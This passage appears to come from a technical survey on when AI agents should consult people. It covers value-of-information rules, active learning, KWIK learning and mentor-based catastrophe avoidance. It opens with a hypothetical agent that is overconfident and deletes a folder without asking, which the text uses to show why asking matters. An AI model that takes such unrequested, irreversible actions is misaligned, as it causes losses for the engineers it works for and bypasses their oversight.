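Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that nobody needs the dangerous folder. It calculates that a perfect answer is worth 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 minutes, so it deletes the folder without asking. If engineers actually need half of the folders it is this sure about, deleting without asking loses an average of 95 minutes per folder, while asking first would gain 5. The question was therefore worth 100 minutes, 500 times the agent's estimate. Using a confidence threshold or information gain to decide whether to ask wouldn't have helped, because both rely on the same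 belief.

High stakes can help keep an agent from stopping too early when it is only moderately overconfident. In one of Dong and colleagues' medical cases, the agent was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, and a rule to stop at 90% confidence would have given that wrong diagnosis. With a reward of 10, the agent valued another question at 0.70, well above its cost of 0.05, so it continued and correctly diagnosed constipation after 13 questions. In an animal game with a reward of 1, it stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and was right, while the 90% rule would have kept it asking until the seventeenth.

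Dong and colleagues also checked how well the models' probabilities matched their success rates. The match was reasonable for animals but worse for diseases, where a mistake would matter more. They argue that the rule still performed well and that better calibration would improve it. That is fair for calibration errors of that size, but an agent with no doubts still needs the fixed approval requirements described earlier.

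### Where the utilities come from

The folder example also assumed that a mistake wastes 200 minutes. Nobody gives an agent figures like this, and Dong and colleagues chose their rewards of 1 and 10 themselves. REVOIR has a language model estimate how good each outcome would be. In the trivia experiment, an automated judge scored the final answers in much the same way as REVOIR makes its estimates. The judge agreed with people in 41 of the 57 comparisons where people preferred one answer.

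Rough estimates are often good enough. If the agent is 90% confident and a question takes six minutes, it should ask about the folder whether the loss from a mistake would be 61 minutes or a million. An error in the estimate matters only if it puts the loss on the wrong side of 60 minutes, which could easily happen if the agent takes a folder of customer records for temporary files. The designer can guard against this by setting a minimum loss for each type of folder or action, which is easier than estimating the loss for every folder.

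The cost of asking, c, is also uncertain, as discussed in the previous section. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They note that a designer could substitute a better cost model without changing the rule.

### Looking one question ahead

Both systems estimate the value of a question as if the agent would act right after the answer. This can go wrong when questions are only useful together. Suppose deleting a larger folder would save 60 minutes if nobody needed it and lose 400 if anyone did, and that only Ana and Ben might need it. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that each of them has finished with it. If it asks Ana and she says yes, deleting would still lose 32 minutes on average (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 400 = −32). Her answer can't change the decision, so asking only her is worth nothing, and the same is true of Ben.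 Asking both is worth 0.64 × 60 ≈ 38 minutes and costs about 11, because the agent only needs to ask Ben if Ana says yes. An agent that looks one question ahead never asks either of them.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is short-sighted in this way, but looking further ahead takes a lot of computation because each question multiplies the number of possible conversations. A fix that takes little computation is to treat "ask Ana and Ben" as a single question, which works if the agent can keep track of the replies. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools and consult a user, reports that agents sometimes ask several questions at once and then match the answers to the wrong questions.

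Looking one step ahead also ignores an answer's effect on later decisions, so it greatly undervalues an answer that settles a hundred of them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that the theory also predicts that a question's value depends on when the agent asks it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that when several agents share one person, no ranking that scores each agent's question separately is optimal.

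### Simulated users and real ones

In both sets of experiments, language models played the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people who acted as customers of an airline or a shop in the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty, and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76, while people scored 93 when compared with one another.

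*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users can both understate and overstate an agent's success with real people. The agent succeeded with 31% of real American participants on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, but with only 39% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. Its success rate was 51% for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

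*AppWorld-UL* offers some evidence in favour of simulation, because a manual check of 312 replies from its simulated user found only 4 wrong. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because each reply can be plausible while the simulated users as a group are much more helpful than real people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 of their conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, so real users would probably send fewer corrections than the experiment assumed.

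Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a simulated user who dismissed a fifth of the agent's questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR hadn't allowed for such replies, yet it still gave the best answers when the answer was final. This makes its lead over the other rules more believable, since they all faced the same user, but it doesn't show how much a real person's answer is worth. An agent that learned the value of asking from cooperative simulators would probably ask real engineers too often, because it would expect clearer answers than they give.

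## How many questions a learner needs

Some answers teach the agent a rule it can apply to many later cases, so learning theorists count the answers a learner needs before it knows the rule. The count can be ten or a billion, depending on whether the learner picks its own questions and whether it is allowed any mistakes.

### Choosing what to ask about

Suppose the company has 1,000 customer accounts, numbered in order of sign-up. At some point it began putting new customers on a new billing system, and nobody recorded when. An agent has to work out which system each account uses. It can ask an engineer to look up an account, which takes the usual six minutes.

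The agent should start with account 500. If that account is on the old system, so are accounts 1 to 499, and the agent asks about account 750 next. If it is on the new system, the agent asks about account 250. Each answer halves the number of places where the switch could have happened, so the agent finds it after ten answers, which take an engineer one hour.

Theorists call this active learning, because the learner picks which examples a person labels. In passive learning, the examples are drawn at random. According to Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning*, the number of labels needed to find a boundary like this one grows as 1/ε with random examples but only as the logarithm of 1/ε with chosen ones, where ε is the share of items the learner may still get wrong.

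| Permitted error | Random labels | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 20 |

These numbers measure label complexity, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines as the number of times a learner queries the labeler.

Dasgupta shows that a learner can fail if it fits one rule to the answers so far and then asks about the item it is least sure of. In one example, items lie in four clusters along a line, with 45% of them at each end and two clusters of 5% in between. A few random labels will probably come only from the big clusters, so the learner draws its boundary in the middle and from then on asks only about items near it. It never asks about one of the small clusters, and it confidently labels that whole cluster wrongly. Its error stays at 5% however many questions it asks, although a different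 boundary would reduce it to 2.5%.

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner devised a safer learner in 1994. It keeps every rule that fits the answers so far and asks about an item only if those rules disagree about it. It does not look for the most informative question, but it still does well on the billing accounts. If accounts come up at random, each answer shrinks the stretch of disputed accounts by a constant fraction on average.

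How quickly the disputed items run out depends on a number called the disagreement coefficient, θ, which the learning theorist Steve Hanneke introduced. Take all the rules that differ from the true one on at most a share r of items. Find the share of items on which any of these rules disagree, and divide it by r. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio can take:

θ = max over r > 0 of [ share of disputed items / r ].

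For the billing accounts, the rules that are wrong about at most 1% of accounts place the switch within ten accounts of its true position, on either side. Their predictions differ on 20 accounts, or 2%, so the ratio θ is 2. With clean labels, the cautious learner needs roughly θ × d × log(1/ε) labels, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. For a single boundary, d is 1.

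### When choosing doesn't help

Now suppose a faulty form may have given the wrong tax code to ten customers who signed up one after another. The list contains 100 separate blocks of ten accounts, and an engineer's report that one account is fine clears only its own block. The agent has to ask about an account in roughly 50 blocks to have an even chance of finding the faulty one. Dasgupta proves in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that for targets this small, any learner needs about 1/ε labels however it chooses its questions, the same as with random labelling.

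The disagreement coefficient reflects this. If no account is faulty, each possible run of ten differs from the truth on only 1% of accounts, but together the runs cover the whole list. The coefficient is therefore 100% divided by 1%, or 100. With a run of one account, it would be 1,000.

Once the agent has found one faulty account, it can locate the ends of the run with two binary searches, so it may help to ask a person for a faulty account directly. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) shows that, for this kind of problem, a learner can need exponentially fewer questions if it can ask a person for a counterexample to its current rule. Asking the engineer "Can you think of a customer with the wrong tax code?" might replace dozens of lookups, if the engineer remembers one.

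A 2010 result, which *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes as a breakthrough, shows that active learning always needs fewer labels in the long run. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is consistent with the point above, because a learner can hold the right rule long before it can show that the rule is right. An agent that guesses "no account is faulty" may be correct from the start and still need about 100 questions to be sure. A company deciding whether to send the invoices needs the agent to be sure.

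The saving also shrinks if no rule in the class is perfect. Suppose the best available rule is wrong on a share ν of items, and the learner's error rate must be within ε of that. The number of labels needed then grows as dν²/ε² for active learning and dν/ε² for passive learning. If ν is 5% and ε is one percentage point, these formulas give 25d and 500d, ignoring constants. Active learning still saves a lot, but halving ε now quadruples the number of questions instead of adding one.

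Earlier bounds on the number of labels an active learner needs included the disagreement coefficient as a factor, which could cancel the saving over passive learning. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed that factor from the leading term, so every class of rules benefits from active learning.

In practice the gains have been much smaller than the theory might suggest. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that with few labels, active learning improved on random choice by only 1% to 4%. Methods that got more out of the same random labels, such as training on altered copies of the examples, improved results by up to 60%. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) tested a detector that people correct as it goes, on 15 categories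 of object. Choosing the questions made no significant difference to the final accuracy in any category, because the budget was large enough for people to correct all the errors in either order. But for metal nuts, choosing the questions let the detector reach its best accuracy in 4 rounds instead of 9. If the engineers' time runs out first, as the company's does, that speed may matter more than the final accuracy.

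### Answering or abstaining

A deployed agent usually can't choose its questions. It has to handle invoices as they come due, and for each one either pick a billing system or get help. Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2022), in *Disagreement-Based Active Learning in Online Settings*, study a learner in this position, which either predicts each item's label or asks for it. They assume that the items follow a stable statistical pattern, so today's invoices resemble yesterday's.

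*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops that assumption in a framework called KWIK. The learner knows a class H of candidate rules, or hypotheses, that includes the true rule. At each step it receives an input, which an adversary may have chosen to be as difficult as possible, and either predicts the output or abstains by replying "I don't know". If it abstains, it sees the correct output, or a noisy version of it.

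A run fails if any prediction is more than ε from the truth, and the learner has to keep the probability of failure below δ. It also has to keep its total number of abstentions below some bound B(ε, δ), which should grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The framework combines two older ones. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner first studies labelled examples and must then be accurate on new ones from the same source. In mistake-bound learning, the learner has to answer every input, in any order, even an adversarial one, and may make a limited number of mistakes. Li and colleagues kept the accuracy requirement from PAC learning and the adversarial input order from mistake-bound learning, but limited abstentions instead of mistakes.

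An agent that can't choose its questions may need to ask many more of them. Suppose the invoices come due in order of sign-up, oldest first. If account 1 is on the old system, account 2 could still be on either one, so the agent has to ask again, and so on until it reaches the first account on the new system. In the worst case it asks 1,000 questions, which take an engineer 100 hours to answer. If it could choose its questions, it could learn the same thing from ten, which take one hour.

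### Three KWIK learners

The simplest KWIK learner for a finite hypothesis class H works by enumeration. It keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If they all make the same prediction for the current input, it makes that prediction. If they disagree, it abstains, sees the answer, and deletes every hypothesis that was wrong. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, and no disagreement is possible once one is left, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

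Li and colleagues illustrate this with the owner of a bar. One patron, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner sees who has come in and wants to predict whether there will be a fight. With ten patrons there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner abstains at most 89 times. An owner who memorised what happened with every possible group might abstain 1,024 times. The true number is lower than 89 because some evenings rule out many pairs. If one patron sits alone and no fight breaks out, that patron isn't the troublemaker, which rules out nine pairs.

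The second learner estimates the bias of a coin. Each abstention lets it see one toss, and it has to keep abstaining until its estimate is good enough. It needs

B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

tosses. Suppose an agent wants to know what share of the tickets that customers mark "urgent" the engineers would also call urgent. To be 95% sure of getting within ten percentage points, it needs 185 answers, which take 18.5 hours. To get within five points, it needs 738. Randomness makes this much harder than the billing problem, where one answer settles the matter for that account permanently.

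The third learner predicts a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. In Li and colleagues' example, a traveller looks for the route with the lowest total cost among three. Each stretch of road has some of three features, and its cost is the sum of their weights. After one trip along the middle route, the traveller knows that a stretch with all three features costs 3 and a stretch with only the first costs 1, so a stretch with the second and third must cost 2. The trip doesn't determine the cost of a stretch with only the third feature, so the learner abstains. The traveller then tries that stretch and finds that it costs 0.

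A learner using ordinary regression might settle on a weight of 1 for each feature. It would then estimate the top route's cost at 14 and the middle route's at 13, and always take the middle route, although the top route's true cost is 12. The KWIK learner avoids this because it separates the costs it can deduce from those it would have to guess. Without noise, it abstains at most d times, which here means at most three.

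With noise, Li and colleagues report a bound that grows as d³/ε⁴, apart from logarithms, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. For three features and an ε of 0.1, that expression comes to 270,000. A staff of three could not answer that many questions, though the formula omits constants and so doesn't predict the actual number. Doubling the number of features multiplies the expression by 8, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 16.

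### Why this matters for exploration

Li and colleagues developed KWIK for reinforcement learning, where the agent's own choices determine which situations it meets. An agent that always takes the middle route collects data only about that route. Because its inputs don't come from a stable source, the bounds used here must hold for any order of inputs.

An earlier algorithm, Rmax, keeps track of which actions the agent has tried often enough, in which states, to predict the result. It assumes that the others yield the highest possible reward, so the agent tries them. This limits the total number of steps on which the agent behaves much worse than it could.

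Li and colleagues derive the number of tries an agent needs by treating each possible result of each action in each state as a separate coin with an unknown bias. A small world with ten states and four actions has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 probabilities to learn, and for an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, each requires 485 observations. One try of an action gives an observation for all ten possible next states, so the agent needs 485 tries for each of the 40 state-action pairs, or 19,400 in total.

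In this setting, an agent that answers "I don't know" runs an experiment, which takes no one's time. That is fine in a simulator, but no agent should run 485 experiments on an action that might wipe a live database, so some theorists have the agent ask a mentor instead.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Forbidding mistakes can greatly increase the number of questions a learner needs. Suppose one of the 1,000 accounts belongs to the company itself and must not get an invoice. An agent that may make mistakes can assume that every account is ordinary, and it will be wrong at most once. A KWIK learner has to ask about each new account until it reaches the company's own, which could take 999 questions.

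Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use this class to show how large the gap can be. If each account has an n-bit number, there are 2ⁿ accounts. One mistake is still enough, but a learner that may not make any can need 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions, which is more than a billion for 30 bits. Li and colleagues mention a similar gap for rules that require several conditions at once. With 40 possible conditions, a learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of a million abstentions.

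Sayedi and colleagues asked how much a learner gains if it may make k mistakes. In the billing example with k = 1, there are 1,001 possible places for the switch (including before the first account and after the last). When an invoice comes due, the agent counts how many of the remaining places would put that account on the old system and how many on the new. If the smaller group contains at least 32 places, about the square root of 1,001, the agent asks, and the answer rules out at least 32 places. Otherwise it assumes the larger group is right.

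The agent can ask about 31 questions like this before it runs out of places. If it makes its one mistake, fewer than 32 places remain, and it can check them one by one with about 30 more questions. Adjusting the cut-off as the list shrinks brings the total down to about √(2|H|), or 45. The same strategy solves an old puzzle in which someone with two eggs has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. They can skip floors with the first egg, but after it breaks they have to go up one floor at a time with the other.

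If the learner may make k mistakes, the bound is (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. A learner that may make nine mistakes about the accounts doesn't need to abstain, because it can always go with the majority and halve the list each time it is wrong. The next table gives the total worst-case time, counting six minutes per question and, from the folder example, either 200 or 20 minutes per mistake.

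| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed | Minutes, if a mistake costs 200 | Minutes, if a mistake costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | about 45 | 470 | 290 |
| 2 | about 30 | 580 | 220 |
| 3 | about 22 | 732 | 192 |
| 9 | 0 | 1,800 | 180 |

The company gets the best guarantee by allowing one mistake if each mistake loses it 200 minutes, and by never having the agent ask if each loses it 20. Allowing no mistakes loses the least time only if a single mistake loses more than about 95 hours. Some things an agent could do to a customer database would lose that much, but very few of the things it does in a day would.

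The methods so far require the learner to keep a list of every hypothesis, which is impossible for large classes. Sayedi and colleagues also give efficient methods for particular kinds of rule. Suppose a project has 20 packages, and its build breaks whenever any of certain unknown ones has changed. If exactly one undecided package has changed, and none that is known to cause trouble, the agent asks, and the answer settles that package. If two or more undecided packages have changed, it predicts a broken build, and if that is wrong, it has cleared all of them. Each question settles at least one package and each mistake at least two, so an agent that makes M mistakes asks at most 20 − 2M questions. It therefore makes at most ten mistakes, while the best learner that never asks can make 20.

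The bound for a general finite class can be far too high for a particular one. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) define a measure that gives the number of abstentions a particular class requires for a given number of mistakes. Li and colleagues had listed the lack of such a measure for KWIK as an open problem.

### Strange inputs

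These bounds all depend on the list of hypotheses being finite or otherwise well behaved. If the company switches systems at some exact invoice amount, and amounts can take any value, an adversary can always pick an amount between the highest known to be "old" and the lowest known to be "new". The learner then has no limit on its mistakes or abstentions.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a setting between a stable world and a fully hostile one. Ordinary inputs come from a fixed source, but an adversary can insert as many others as it likes. The learner can abstain on inserted inputs without penalty, but is penalized for mistakes and for abstaining on ordinary inputs. Earlier work showed that learning in this setting is possible for every class of finite VC dimension if the learner knows in advance what ordinary inputs look like.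 Yu and Blanchard remove that requirement, provided the adversary fixes its inputs beforehand.

Over T inputs, their learner makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and T^(1−α) needless abstentions, where the designer picks α between 0 and 1/3. With a million inputs and α = 1/4, both come to about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable, even for some of the simplest classes. For any learner, an adversary can force either about 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions in a million inputs.

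The needless abstentions become a shrinking share of the inputs, as a budget with a falling rate requires. But abstentions on inserted inputs aren't counted at all, and inserted inputs could make up half of everything the agent sees. Leaving them uncounted makes sense if the system can fall back on a safe default, such as hiding a suspicious post. It makes less sense if an engineer has to look at each strange input, since strange inputs probably take longer to review than ordinary ones.

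These models also differ in what the learner sees. A KWIK learner sees the correct answer only when it abstains, much as an agent gets an engineer's answer only by asking. Yu and Blanchard's learner sees it every time, though they extend their results to a learner that sees it only after making a prediction. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) covers a language model that learns when to reply "I don't know" from partial feedback on its replies, possibly from a hostile user. Anyone who applies one of these bounds to an agent has to check which of these situations the agent is in.

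### What the bounds assume

KWIK learning assumes that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. Suppose a dozen customers on the new billing system asked to go back to the old one. The agent has found the date of the switch, so all its remaining hypotheses make the same wrong prediction for those customers. It will send their invoices through the wrong system without asking, and because it sees answers only when it abstains, it may never find out.

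Li and colleagues also listed this as an open problem. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes the assumption by allowing the best rule in the class to be slightly wrong. A learner that succeeds under the relaxed definition still gives an efficient reinforcement learner, but learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems. Using a larger class that allows for exceptions also protects the agent, but if any account could be an exception, the agent must again ask about every one.

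The true rule also has to stay the same. Even Yu and Blanchard's adversary controls only the inputs, not the rule that labels them. If the company moves 50 accounts to the new system in June, the agent keeps using what it learned in May. No fixed total of questions, whether a KWIK bound or an advice budget, can be enough in a world that keeps changing, because an agent that has stopped asking has no way to notice a change. The remedy is for the agent to use some of its questions to check things it thinks it knows. If each of the company's 60 agents checked one such belief a day, the engineers would spend six hours answering, a quarter of their time. If 5% of the beliefs were out of date, they would find about three a day.

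Another assumption is that the answers are right, or at least that their errors average out. The ten-question search for the billing switch has no protection against a wrong answer. If the engineer is right 94% of the time, all ten answers are correct only 54% of the time, and an error on the first question can put the estimated boundary hundreds of accounts from the true one. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises the chance of getting all ten right to about 90%, if the errors are independent, but triples the engineer's work. Repetition doesn't help with a reviewer who has begun approving everything, because they will give the same wrong answer each time.

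Finally, KWIK counts every abstention equally, so it doesn't reward a learner for spreading out its questions. The coin learner asks its 185 questions on the first 185 urgent tickets, whenever they arrive. Turan's simulated reviewer starts to tire at 25 questions a day, so the agent would have to spread its questions over eight days to avoid fatiguing the reviewer, leaving other urgent tickets waiting.

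## Asking a mentor when one mistake is irreparable

In the billing example, the company could weigh questions against mistakes because it could measure a mistake in hours. It couldn't do that if an agent wiped the customer database and its backups. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study such mistakes in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, which includes a serious medical error as well as a global disaster.

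### The model

The agent works for T steps. At each step t it sees an input x_t, such as a description of the situation and the command it might run. It either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run:

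μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. To keep the total risk over a million steps to about 1%, the risk per step has to average about one in 100 million. This is why Plaut and colleagues don't use learning theory's usual goal of shrinking the average loss per step towards zero. An agent can meet that goal and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

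The agent never sees the payoffs, because people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers.

Regret measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor would have done on the same inputs. Plaut and colleagues define it as the logarithm of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. If the mentor's chance is 99% and the agent's is 90%, the regret is about 0.095. An earlier version of the paper used the difference between the two chances, which is 0.09 here and can't exceed 1.

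As T grows, the agent's total regret must fall to zero and its number of queries must grow sublinearly, which is the falling-rate budget described earlier. Low regret means little if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, perhaps nobody should build the system.

### Carrying an answer over to similar cases

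An agent that asks about only some inputs needs a reason to trust the mentor's answers on the others. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If x and x′ are two inputs and m(x) is the mentor's action for x, then

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. In words, doing what the mentor advised in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would advise now.

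Suppose an engineer told an agent to delete a log folder that nobody had opened for 300 days, and the agent now finds one that nobody has opened for 290. If L is 0.001 per day, following the old answer adds at most one percentage point of risk.

The assumption depends on how the system measures distance. As in the accident with the tilde, two delete commands can look almost the same as text and differ enormously in risk. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the situation would place such cases far apart. The agent needs to know only how far a new input is from the nearest relevant old one, not L or the description itself. But that distance has to reflect danger, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem.

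Without the assumption, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the agent must make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible with a sublinear number of queries, even for some simple kinds of mentor.

### Why the agent can still fail

Even with local generalisation, no agent that makes sublinearly many queries can succeed in every environment. The proof builds an environment in which each answer helps only in one small region.

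Suppose an agent may ask 10,000 questions in a million steps. Inputs fall at random on a line of length 1, which the proof divides into, say, 20,000 sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe in the middle. This rise is gradual enough that local generalisation holds with L = 1. But the agent learns nothing about neighbouring sections from an answer about one section, because both actions are equally safe at the border.

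The agent never asks the mentor about at least 10,000 sections. It can only guess in those sections, so it chooses the wrong action on about 250,000 steps, each with an average 1 in 80,000 risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−3.1), or 4%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

With 20,000 questions the agent could have covered every section, but the proof could then use 40,000 sections, leaving the agent a chance of about 21%. More questions help in a run of fixed length, but if their share of the steps shrinks as runs get longer, the agent's chance always gets worse. With a million questions in a billion steps, and two million sections, its chance is below one in 30 trillion.

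With one section per step, each wrong action would do so little harm that even an agent that was wrong every time would have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe. For the general proof, Plaut and colleagues therefore set the number of sections to the square root of the product of questions and steps, which grows faster than the number of questions and more slowly than the number of steps. In the worst case, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe then falls to zero. Its regret approaches 1 when measured as a difference in chances and grows without limit when measured in logarithms.

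Engineers' decisions in a real company follow patterns, so an agent wouldn't face 20,000 unrelated coin flips. The theorem rules out a guarantee that assumes nothing about how the mentor decides.

### An algorithm that works for learnable mentors

The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and could learn in a setting without catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues cover two cases. In one, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that sees the right answer after every guess. For the 1,000 billing accounts, the dimension is nine. In the other, the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that an adversary can influence them but can't concentrate them on a few chosen points. The adversary then can't always pick an invoice amount in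 the gap between the highest "old" and the lowest "new".

The agent starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives each policy equal weight. At each step it does the following.

1. With a small probability p, it asks the mentor, and then reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
2. Otherwise it draws one policy at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and looks at the action that policy proposes.
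3. It searches the inputs that earlier triggered a question for being unfamiliar, and on which the mentor chose that same action. If the nearest one is further away than a set distance, it asks the mentor. If not, it takes the action.

The random questions make mistakes rare, and the distance check makes each remaining mistake nearly harmless. Suppose a single number describes the input, the run lasts a million steps, and we ignore constants and logarithms. The algorithm then sets p to 10% and the distance to 0.0001. It makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001 × L, so the total is at most about 0.01 when L = 1. Each mistake in the impossible environment was also tiny, but the agent made 250,000 of them.

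With these settings, a policy loses about 0.7% of its weight each time it disagrees with the mentor, so one that is wrong on 1% of the 100,000 random questions ends up with less than a thousandth of its starting weight.

Keeping the list of policies is a serious practical obstacle. The list could need 410,000 entries with a VC dimension of 1, which a computer can handle easily, but about 10²⁸ with a VC dimension of 5.

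### What "the query rate goes to zero" means

Plaut and colleagues prove that the expected number of queries grows no faster than

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)),

apart from constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions of the input. For a million steps, that comes to about 100,000 queries if n = 1 and about 720,000 if n = 10. The exponent is below 1 for every n, so the share of steps with a query does go to zero, but it can take extremely long.

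| Steps | Share with a query, n = 1 | Regret, n = 1 | Share with a query, n = 10 | Regret, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 0.1 | 85% | 0.72 |
| 1 million | 10% | 0.01 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 1 billion | 3% | 0.001 | 61% | 0.37 |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 0.0001 | 52% | 0.27 |

Halving the share requires a run 64 times longer if n = 1 and about four trillion times longer if n = 10. The regret for n = 10 is just as discouraging, since a value of 0.52 allows the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to be about 40% lower than the mentor's after the mentor has answered on most of the million steps.

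The rows also describe separate runs. The algorithm fixes p at the start from the planned length of the run, so an agent with p = 10% asks random questions as often on its last day as on its first. Only its questions about unfamiliar inputs become rarer as it learns, though an engineer who has heard that the agent "becomes self-sufficient" might reasonably expect the random ones to become rarer too.

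Even when the number of questions grows sublinearly, it can also be far more than the staff can answer. The company's 60 agents take 30,000 actions a day, so if they shared everything they learned, they would reach a million steps in 33 days. Even for n = 1, answering the resulting 100,000 questions would take 10,000 hours, and the three engineers have 800 hours in that time.

These figures are upper bounds on how many questions the problem requires, and a better algorithm might ask fewer. This one does ask roughly that many, because the random questions alone come to p × T.

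### Earning reward as well as staying safe

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) later found such an improvement while solving a harder problem, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The first model compares the agent with the mentor only on the inputs that the agent meets, so its regret leaves out the harm of steering into a situation where even the mentor would do badly. The agent in that model also has no goal beyond avoiding catastrophe. The later paper studies decision processes in which an action can change the agent's state permanently, and it also requires the agent to earn a high reward.

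The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. The agent can't ignore an untried action, which might lead to Heaven, and it can't risk trying it. A mentor solves this by showing the agent which action leads to Heaven.

Their definition of regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting state. Some earlier definitions compared the two only in the states the agent reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell has no regret, since every action there is equally bad.

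They first show that any standard learning algorithm that normally sees the right answer at every step still works, though with more mistakes, if it sees the answer only on randomly chosen steps. They then add the distance check, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. Finally, they prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment the model allows also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

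That last result follows because the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones where "catastrophe" means ending up somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone. An agent could avoid catastrophe in the usual sense by doing nothing, but to avoid this kind too, it must stay close to the mentor's path and collect similar rewards. The loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret.

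The new query bound is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, that gives about 32,000 queries for n = 1 and about 534,000 for n = 10, so the earlier bound was not tight. The loss of reward has the same exponent. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the loss could reach about 3% of the maximum reward for n = 1 and more than half for n = 10.

Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Part of the trouble is that their agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking, so its questions have to cover the whole space of situations. They expect that a starting set of recorded decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions. The company would have such a set if it had kept its engineers' past answers.

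### Deferring without a measure of distance

Another line of work has the agent judge unfamiliarity from its own uncertainty about the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that considers the most probable models of its environment, up to a set share of its total belief, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. It tends to defer to a mentor when the mentor might do much better than that worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero while the agent comes to perform at least as well as the mentor. They don't show how fast the probability falls, so it could take arbitrarily long. Computing the agent's beliefs is also intractable in general.

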